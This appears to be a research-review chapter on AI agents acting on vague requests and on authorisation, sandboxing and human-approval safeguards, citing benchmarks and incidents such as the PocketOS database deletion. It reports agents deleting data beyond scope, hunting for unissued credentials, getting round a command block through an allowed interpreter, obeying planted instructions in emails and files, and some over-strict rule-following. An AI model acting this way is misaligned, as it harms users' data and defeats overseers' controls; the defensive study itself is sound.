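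In Anthropic's incident log, the instruction "cancel my job" left only the choice of job open, while "clean up old branches" left open both which branches to delete and how far the deletion should reach. Anthropic classifies the job case as "agent-inferred parameters" and the branch case as "scope escalation".

A vague detail can mislead an agent more than a missing one. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed details from complete task descriptions. When a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made confident but wrong assumptions. The researchers suggest that an agent may notice the gap more easily when the detail is missing altogether.

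### UnderSpecBench

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents go wrong on such requests. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour.

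Each task family started with one fully explicit request, and substituting phrases in it produced 31 variants. The 32 versions covered every combination of four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target and two levels of blast radius, for a total of 2,208 prompts across all families. Within a family, the files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording.

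A program scored each run by comparing the state of the system before and after it. The program checked whether the agent had performed the intended action, changed the wrong object, or gone beyond the necessary scope. A run was a safe success only if the agent did the intended thing and nothing else, so deleting the right branch with a command that also removed neighbouring branches did not count.

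The researchers tested three models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and also tested two of them in their developers' own harnesses. The table shows the share of runs with each outcome. The fourth column includes only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Crossed a boundary | Crossed a boundary, if it acted | Stopped to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
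| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The higher range in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only runs in which the agent acted. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

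An unclear target did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the request named a unique target to 8.6% when it described the target most vaguely. The share of these runs that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Making the action unclear had a smaller effect, lowering safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible object from their surroundings instead of checking which one the user meant.

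The steep fall is partly a result of the design. The vaguest descriptions fitted several objects and only one counted as correct, so most guesses were bound to be wrong. More tellingly, the agents kept guessing. They acted on 59.5% of requests with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% of those with the clearest.

The blast radius described in the request made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live one. In the runs where they acted, they succeeded safely 42.4% and 43.0% of the time, respectively. Only the wording of the request changed, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same thing in both versions. Still, a careful human operator would probably slow down on reading that a system was live.

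How often agents exceeded the necessary scope depended much more on the type of system than on how the request described it. They did so in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as managing a list of reported faults, and in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure tasks such as changing quotas or alerts. A fault report is a single object, whereas an alert rule can cover services that the user never mentioned.

These figures do not predict how often agents cause accidents at work, because the models were fairly small and every run was fully autonomous, with no approval step where a person could have noticed the wrong branch name. The averages also give all 32 versions of a task equal weight, and nobody knows how often real users write requests as vague as the vaguest ones.

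### Larger and newer models

Larger models also have trouble recognising when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task. The other is the same except for a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradiction, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts scores zero and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

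The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On requests with an ambiguous action, no model passed more than 53.3%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but 59.1% of those they should have declined. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the tasks it should have declined than on those it should have carried out.

As in UnderSpecBench, the stakes had little effect on whether models held back. They correctly did so in 58.5% of cases when the task would have changed something and in 61.8% when it required only a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Similarly, the office agent might delete the nine files before asking whether the clerk still needed them.

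Models can also treat a question as a request for action. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) had a language model continue 100 real coding sessions in the user's place, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a certain design, and Kimi K3 agreed that the design was wrong and changed three files.

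Some of these edits were harmless. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, because the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Across all of Lim and Neo's scenarios, about seven sessions in ten received the lowest possible score for overreach. Claude Code's automated reviewer has a rule that "can we fix this?" is a question and does not authorise a change.

### The PocketOS deletion

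On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms.

PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, agree on what the agent did to the database. On a PocketOS machine, the agent found an access token that allowed far more than the task required, and used it to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's account, confirms that the deletion ran immediately. The same deletion through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it. A Railway employee described the same difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about an unrelated deletion on 13 April.

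The events before the command are less well documented. PocketOS's version comes from its founder, Crane, who wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential mismatch and decided on its own to fix it by deleting a volume. Abdelwahab also says that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but a hosting company's records would normally show the command and not the conversation that led to it. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry includes the word "reportedly" in its headline.

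The agent's explanation is weaker evidence. When Crane asked it why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it may be a plausible story rather than a record of what led to the command, because a language model writes such an answer from the text in its context, which by then included the question and the damage.

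Railway recovered Crane's data from separate disaster backups after he had written in his post that the newest usable backup was three months old. His customers spent a Saturday without their recent bookings. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both companies confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced a 48-hour window for undoing deletions, including those made by programs.

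Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS as an example of an underspecified instruction, because nothing in the request enforced the limit to staging. If Crane's account is right, the example fits only partly, because the task was in staging and nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent decided to delete on its own, then misjudged how far the deletion would reach. A more precise request might not have prevented that.

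### What makes an agent ask

The agents in UnderSpecBench asked more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues attribute this to whether the agent has something specific to ask about. An agent that finds 14 files in a folder can ask which ones the user means. If the user had written "sort out the drafts situation", the agent would have no specific detail to ask about, so it might guess or stop with a vague report. A larger blast radius makes an action more dangerous but doesn't leave another fact missing for the agent to ask about.

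The results support this explanation better for targets than for aims. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, the share of runs that ended in a question rose from 30.2% to 63.1% as the aim became less clear, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level.

The harness also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this.

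In that comparison, the model did not commit fewer violations where it asked more questions. It crossed a boundary in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. Its safe success rate was lower in Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. The benchmark may undervalue questions, because each run ended when the agent asked one, without anyone answering it.

The harness had a much larger effect in a second benchmark, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 500 harmless tasks that could all be finished without exceeding the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. This caution did not seem to reduce task completion. Averaged over three models, agents finished 74.8% of tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code.

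One of their tasks closely resembles the clerk's request. The user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the backup.

Users can reduce such errors by saying what the agent is allowed to do. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the request included a paragraph on what the user consented to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. For GLM-4.6, the rate rose from zero to 17.1% when the paragraph was removed. In the larger benchmark, where the tasks also varied in other ways, the difference for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points. Stating the limits probably helps in general, but perhaps much less than it did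 in the 76-task test.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about every gap would be little use to the clerk, who could delete the files in the time it took to answer. Pu and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, list three costs of asking: it interrupts the user, it holds up the work, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. They argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs. If the answer would settle the matter, a simple version of the rule is to ask when

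*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong guess and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose the office agent's guess about what "old" means has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a question takes a minute of the clerk's time. If a deleted file would take two hours to rewrite, guessing loses 24 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the clerk could restore the files from a recycle bin in two minutes, guessing loses 24 seconds on average, so the agent should go ahead. The agents in UnderSpecBench responded to the chance of a wrong guess (*p*), at least when the target was unclear, but hardly at all to the loss it would cause (*L*).

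Pu and colleagues reported the benefits and drawbacks of asking for clarification separately. Agents could question a simulated user, who always answered questions about the missing details. On one set of tasks that involved many tools, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%. Being able to ask raised the share of tasks completed by 32 percentage points for both (counting a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded). GPT-5.2 asked more questions to achieve the same gain, and a language model judged that it asked unnecessary ones in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything.

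Asking more questions sometimes helped. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its completion rate rose from 69% to 91%, the highest of any model tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, and its completion rate did not improve.

Agents also adjust to what they are told about the user. When told that the user was waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124. Asking questions increased the share of each task it completed by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so it kept about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. Whether fewer interruptions justify the smaller benefit depends on the value of the executive's time, which the test could not measure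 because the user was simulated.

Extra questions can also hinder the work by bringing irrelevant answers into the agent's context, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of 700 underspecified programming tasks. The paper argues that an agent should ask only for details that affect the result and that the user is likely to know. For example, the clerk can say which brochure is finished, but perhaps not which folder the file server uses for temporary copies.

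Telling a model to ask when unsure may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method gives one reward for asking only when the query is ambiguous and another for asking a useful question. The second compares how probable a separate, unchanging model finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

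gain = log *P*(correct answer | query, reply) − log *P*(correct answer | query).

The question "Could you clarify?" would earn little reward, because the clerk's reply might add nothing. A more specific question, such as "Do you mean files nobody has opened for a year, or files with a newer version?", should earn more. However, the method trains models to answer questions, and its reward does not account for the consequences of a wrong action.

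Another approach is to ask for clarification only after something goes wrong. In the main example from *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a tool call fails because information is missing, and a separate model then writes a question for the user. This works well for a flight search without a date. It would not protect the clerk's files, because a delete call with nine valid file names succeeds even if they are not the files the clerk meant.

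## Whose authority the agent uses and how far it reaches

When the office agent deletes nine drafts, the file server accepts the command because the agent has logged in as the clerk, who may delete anything in that folder. The server would also have accepted a command to delete all 14 files, because it checks the account's permissions and has no record of what the clerk asked for.

An agent can take any action that its credentials and harness allow, whether or not anyone has authorised it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, relates this gap to an old distinction in computer security between authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which decides whether they may have what they ask for. A valid login only authenticates the requester, but many systems treat it as authorisation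 too. In the terms of Ying and colleagues, an agent becomes safer as the set of executable actions shrinks towards the set of authorised ones.

### Credentials that cover more than the task

Users often connect an agent to a service by giving it a token with a list of permissions, known as scopes. A scope for sending email lets the agent send any message to anyone. As Surapani and colleagues point out, it does not record which task needs the message, who may receive it or when the task ends. Similarly, the big cloud providers' permission systems can restrict an agent to certain kinds of tool, but not to the calls that one user's task requires.

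Companies have long given ordinary programs access tokens with broad permissions, but developers decide in advance what those programs will do with them. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote, so it may use any permission the token grants.

Agents also look for credentials that nobody gave them, as one in Anthropic's log did after a login error. A service normally accepts any working token, even if its owner issued it for another purpose. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocks these searches because the tokens may belong to a different task.

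It is easy to accidentally give an agent access to credentials it doesn't need. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four coding agents in isolated containers and reports that the test software unintentionally let every agent read the keys to four companies' services. One agent printed all four keys, but no agent used a key meant for another company's agent.

When asked for read-only billing access, the agent at Anthropic chose a full administrative role. It was seeking new authority rather than borrowing an existing credential. Such a role normally stays in place until someone removes it, so without the automated reviewer the error could have outlasted the task.

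### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic example of misplaced authority. It describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. According to UT Austin's lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler also updated the system's billing file, which customers could not change themselves. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to it. The compiler could, so it overwrote the bills.

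The compiler had authority from two sources. The customer let it write to the customer's own files, and the system let it write to the billing file. Its request to the operating system did not show which authority it was using.

The office agent's payment tool has the same weakness. If the sentence about an older balance leads the agent to make a second payment of £450, the bank receives a valid token, and the payee, account and amount all match what the harness allows. The payment passes both checks because the agent uses the company's authority, even though the printer, who has no authority over the account, prompted it.

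Surapani and colleagues give three reasons an agent is harder to protect than the compiler. Its decisions are probabilistic and depend on everything in its context. The authority it uses may have passed through several people and programs. The attacker's request arrives inside an email or document, not as an explicit command that software could reject.

The incident at Tymshare, the company that ran the machine, convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities. Here, a capability is a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it, whereas CaMeL's capabilities are tags on data. If the compiler had required customers to supply a capability for the output file, none of them could have supplied one for the billing file, because they had no permission to use it. An equivalent for the office agent would be permission to make one payment of less than £500 to Harlow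 Print today. Paying the £480 would use up that permission, so the agent could not then pay the £450. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this approach all the way from the user to the tool.

### When a guess becomes an order

Authority becomes harder to trace when an agent gives part of its task to a subagent. Suppose the office agent decides that "old" means unopened for a year, picks nine files and tells a filing subagent to delete them. The instruction lists the nine file names but doesn't include the word "old", so the subagent has no reason to ask what "old" means and treats the office agent's guess as an order.

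A reviewer that watches only the subagent has the same problem. Claude Code's automated reviewer judges actions against the user's messages, but inside a subagent the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic deals with this by running the reviewer at hand-over, when it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote, recognise it as the agent's own choice, and refuse the hand-over.

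The reviewer runs a second check when the subagent finishes, because a subagent may start with a legitimate task and then obey planted text in something it reads. The reviewer examines everything the subagent did before the results go back to the first agent. If it finds a problem, the harness adds a warning to the results but does not discard them. The warning can influence what the first agent does next, but it cannot undo a deletion the subagent has already made. Anthropic's post does not give separate error rates for the two checks.

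The limits of a task can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for payment, and the agent passes this to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which program called it but can't detect that an email led to the call.

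### Authority drift

Surapani and colleagues use "authority drift" for cases where an agent ends up using permission that is broader, harder to trace to a person or longer-lasting than the permission it had at the start. The finance subagent shows the first two kinds. The third can happen without any hand-over, because a token rarely expires when the task ends. If the clerk's request takes the agent all week, the bank token may still work on Friday even though the clerk cancelled the invoice on Wednesday.

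Drift is hard to notice because each step may be permitted. Suppose Harlow Print sends a bill for £900. The office agent must ask before paying that much, but it could pay £450 today and £450 tomorrow, and both payments would be allowed. The company wanted a person to see large payments, but the harness only checks payments one at a time.

Information can accumulate in the same way. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues name limiting such combinations as one of the field's main unsolved problems.

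Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give an example that shows why checking single actions cannot be enough. An agent is investigating a failed software release. It may select an unreviewed version, record a review and send live traffic to the selected version, but it must never send live traffic to an unreviewed one. Two possible sequences are:

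- select the unreviewed version, record a review, send traffic
- select the unreviewed version, send traffic

Both sequences end in the same action, although the first is safe and the second is forbidden. A check on that action alone can't distinguish them, so it must either block the safe sequence or allow the forbidden one.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Least privilege applies to an agent at several levels. The company could hide the payment tool during tasks that involve no payments. When the tool is available, the harness could restrict the payee and amount. It could also return only the parts of a bank statement the task requires and stop a filing subagent from inheriting the right to pay.

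A common way to limit how long an agent has access is to issue a token only when the agent needs it. But the agent must already have some credential to request that token. Surapani and colleagues describe a two-stage solution. A first credential proves which program is running but does not authorize it to do anything. The agent then proposes a particular call, and a server issues a short-lived token for that call after checking the user, the policy and the arguments. Somebody who steals the first credential still has to get past those checks.

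Some tokens also let their holder add conditions but never remove them. The office agent could add "Harlow Print only" and "one use" to its payment token before passing it to a payments subagent. If planted text later misled the subagent, it still couldn't pay anyone else. This works only if the bank's software can interpret the conditions, and Surapani and colleagues regard most tokens of this kind designed for agents as early proposals.

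A token's lifetime can also be too short. If it expires halfway through a long job, the agent has to ask again, and users who receive too many such requests may grant broad permission to make them stop.

### Permissions taken from the current request

Someone still has to decide what the narrow token should cover. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes deriving the limits from the user's latest request. Its gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, reads only the authenticated user's message and ignores attachments, web pages and tool results. It then produces a short-lived record, called a certificate, that lists the kinds of action the user requested, the objects they may affect, any limits on amounts and an expiry time.

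The gateway then removes every tool that the certificate does not cover before the model sees the list. When the model proposes a call, the gateway compares the target and amount with the certificate. A certificate can only narrow what the agent's credentials already allow:

tools offered for this request ⊆ tools the credentials allow.

A faulty certificate therefore cannot give the agent new powers, but it may fail to remove the ones the task does not need.

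Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, the first certificate permits only reading. The gateway issues a second certificate, which permits deletion, after the user chooses a record.

Zhu and Wang tested the gateway with three open models, which wrote the certificates and planned the actions. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, no unsafe action ran. However, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which then awaited human review. Of these, 24 exceeded the amount or target in the request. The models identified the kind of action correctly 73% to 85% of the time but the exact target only 18% to 58% of the time. With the clerk's request, they would probably be better at recognising that it called for a deletion than at identifying which files to delete.

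The zero is limited evidence that the certificates work, because the system under the gateway already turned risky changes into drafts, and in a separate test of 176 scripted cases it ran nothing unsafe even without certificates. The safeguards also hindered harmless work. None of 108 harmless trials finished outright, and only 36 produced a draft that a person could approve. When Zhu and Wang applied stricter limits to the recorded runs, all 40 unsafe drafts disappeared, but the number of useful drafts fell from 36 to 15.

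### Checking new subgoals

A certificate for the opening request may not be enough if the agent later changes its plan. Zhu and Wang's other system treats each new subgoal as a request for permission. The user or a trusted policy service first approves a formal description of the task, with its permitted sequences of actions, resources, outstanding duties and forbidden outcomes. When the agent adds or replaces a subgoal, delegates one or combines the results of several, it must submit a structured description of what would follow. Software outside the model then checks that the approved task allows all of it, without considering the agent's written explanation.

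In the release example, suppose the agent replaces "fix the release" with "get the live site to respond". The new subgoal omits the review, so the software rejects it before the agent can redirect any traffic. The software also checks each action just before it runs and requires new approval if the policy or relevant facts have changed since the agent made its plan.

Zhu and Wang built 48 pairs of cases, each with a harmless plan and one that drifted from the task. A list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifting plans reach a forbidden state. A check at the end detected all 33, but too late to prevent them. A third method checked the whole sequence of actions and prevented every forbidden state, but still allowed 11 drifting plans, including some that widened the agent's access or relied on outdated information. The full system stopped all 48 drifting plans and let all 48 harmless plans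 finish.

These results come from a small artificial world. Zhu and Wang designed the cases to cover the faults that their system looks for, no language model planned the actions, and every action and forbidden state had a formal definition. The tests show that the method works once such definitions exist. For a request like "Clear out the old drafts", someone would have to write them before the software could check anything.

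### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

A sandbox can limit an agent without using any information about its task. For example, a strict network rule blocks every outgoing connection except those to addresses on a list. If the office agent can reach only the mail server, the file server and the bank, a planted instruction cannot make it send the supplier list directly to a stranger's website.

The agent could still make the second payment to Harlow Print, because the bank is on the list of approved addresses. A sandbox may stop a program from wiping a disk, as Surapani and colleagues note, but it cannot determine whether the user's task covers a particular email or transfer. Data can also leak through an approved address, as it did in EchoLeak. In another case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site,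 but auto mode blocked it. A network limit would have blocked it only if the site was not on the list, and many programmers need that site every day.

Where a company places a check affects what information the check can use. Software close to the model has access to the clerk's request and the steps so far, but the agent may be able to reach the same tool without going through that software. The bank's server can refuse any payment, but it usually receives only a token and a transfer request. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks, with the final decision made outside the model.

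### A rule in a file and a boundary in software

Many programming teams put a rules file in their project for the agent to read. The file may tell the agent never to use a credential it was not given. Like the Codex message about writable folders, the file can influence the model but does not enforce the rules. Dhuri compared such a file with a gate, a filter that used a fixed list instead of a language model to block forbidden requests to a simulated service.

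Dhuri tested three agents (Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) on tasks that could lead them to cross a boundary. In some tasks, a service refused the agent's request while the documentation described a forbidden alternative. Others contained a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction or a made-up software package. Dhuri ran the tasks with no file, with the rules file and with a neutral file of similar length, and turned off all permission prompts.

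The agents rarely attempted anything forbidden. The gate recorded attempts in five of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode made all of these attempts, and the gate blocked them. When the agents had only the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in seven of 45 runs, and the service rejected them in three of those runs.

We cannot tell from these numbers whether the rules file changed behaviour at the boundaries. Dhuri had planned to run the tasks with and without the rules file, each with the gate on and off, but a script error kept the gate on in every run for three of the four boundaries. The fourth, the invented package, had no gate, and no agent added the package either with the rules file or with no file. With 15 runs per condition at each boundary, the study was also too small for the verdicts Dhuri had registered in advance, and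 a difference of three attempts against two is not evidence either way.

One secondary result suggests that the rules file had some influence. Without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs of the destructive task. With the neutral file, it did so in four of five. With the rules file, no found token reached the service. The agent sent an administrator's token from a backup file in one run, but the gate blocked it. The written rule may have made the agent more careful, but the gate was still needed in that run. Five runs of one agent are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

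Agents can also follow a written rule too strictly. On ordinary programming tasks, Codex passed 99.0% of hidden tests without the file and 67.7% with it, while the other agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. One line in the file required a special key for requests that a program might repeat. Codex added this requirement where the task had not asked for it, although the file also contained an instruction to do exactly what the task asked. Dhuri had not planned this conflict between the two instructions. The file had no measurable effect on the programming errors it was meant to prevent, because no agent made any of the kinds of error Dhuri checked for.

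A gate can block only the requests that someone has listed in advance. A team cannot easily turn "be careful with files that colleagues share" into a filter, so a written rule is useful for that kind of preference. A ban on deleting the live database should be both in the rules file and in the software.

### Protection and completed work

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of enforced limits in six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. They ran the same tasks with each mechanism on and off, and planted misleading instructions in the project files, tools or outside services that the agent used. Programs then checked which parts of the user's task the agent had completed and which harmful effects had occurred. The percentages below are shares of those checks, whereas an attack success rate is a share of attempts.

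| Mechanism | Harmful effects, off | Harmful effects, on | Required work done, off | Required work done, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
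| Permissions for external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |

Blocking the network interfered so much with users' tasks because the task and the attack often needed the same connection. In one task, the agent had to install a software package, and the installation also sent data to the attacker, so cutting the connection stopped both. Read-only mode likewise prevented the agent from making changes the user had requested.

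Some limits improved the work. Without the list of forbidden commands, agents sometimes invalidated a report by copying a secret signing key into it. Blocking the copy left a valid report. The loss in the last row came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start in an untrusted project. The other harnesses completed all the required work.

The averages combine very different results for different products. Limits on file locations reduced harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. An agent can also use an allowed command to get around a restriction. In one run, Qwen Code's harness refused to run an unauthorised program, and the agent then ran it through a Python interpreter that was on the allowed list. In another run, the agent completed the task without the unauthorised program. A user's own allow-rule can leave the same gap if it covers a whole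 interpreter.

Zhu and colleagues tested only one model, GLM-5.2, which followed many of the planted instructions when the limits were off. With a more resistant model, the limits would have fewer harmful actions to prevent. They also tested each mechanism on its own set of two to four tasks, so the table cannot show which mechanism is best. The comparison between having the limits on and off is more reliable because the model and tasks stayed the same.

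A harness may include a useful limit that its users never turn on. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten mechanisms across 40 harnesses. They confirmed 205 cases in which a harness had one of them, and in 109 of those cases the user had to enable it. One of the ten, automatic approval, removes a safeguard instead of adding one. Turning it on raised the share of required work completed from 77.1% to 95.4% and the share of harmful effects from 29.2% to 95.6%. When it was off, a second language model answered the approval requests in place of a person.

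## Asking a person to approve each action

Before the office agent deletes anything, the harness pauses and shows the clerk the nine file names, and the clerk approves or refuses. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agents and found that 15 ask for approval as they work.

Few agents ask for approval of every action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex needs approval to run a command outside the sandbox, use a network connection that the sandbox blocks, or edit a file outside the folders it may write to. The user can approve the action once or, as OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains, approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

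### What the prompt leaves out

An approval prompt usually shows the next command or tool call. That may be enough for a payment, where the payee, account and amount determine most of what will happen. Seeing the command is much less informative when it starts another program. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. In one case, the agent asked for approval to run a project's setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run.

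The clerk's prompt is also incomplete. It lists nine file names but omits that the whole office shares the folder, that the agent is using an account with access to everyone's files, and that the server keeps no copies.

An approval prompt may also leave out what happened earlier in the task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Text planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

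Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information would help. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen, and each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
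| The arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoice example, the last version showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The person had to compare this with the user's instruction. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from organising them could be due to chance, since each version had only 20 volunteers. That further gain also disappeared when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two versions.

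Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had just been shown the relevant facts and half the requests were unsafe. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found in three user studies that people also missed small but important errors in a long, detailed list of an agent's steps.

### Approving exactly what runs

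An approval protects the user only if the harness runs the action the user saw. Suppose the clerk approves deleting nine files, and the agent adds a tenth before the command runs. If the harness recorded only that the clerk approved a deletion, the command would delete all ten.

European payment rules address the same problem by requiring that the code a customer enters to confirm an online payment be tied to the amount and payee shown on the screen. Changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply this standard to agents. They were able to measure whether an action could change between approval and execution in eight agent runtimes, and in four of them it could.

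The user also relies on the description shown on the screen, and an agent that writes this description itself may leave something out if it has obeyed planted text. Kodathala and colleagues therefore have separate software write the description from the tool call itself and run only the stored copy of that call. When 15 language models acted as the approver, these descriptions raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%, though the models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. The researchers did not test human approvers, who might read less carefully than a model does.

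### Whether people read the prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it blamed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. But when Claude Code asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time.

A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people are careless, because most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI found that its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests from its staff's Codex sessions, a higher share than Claude Code's users approved. Rejections are also hard to interpret, because a user may reject a plan that is dangerous, but probably more often rejects one because they wanted something else built.

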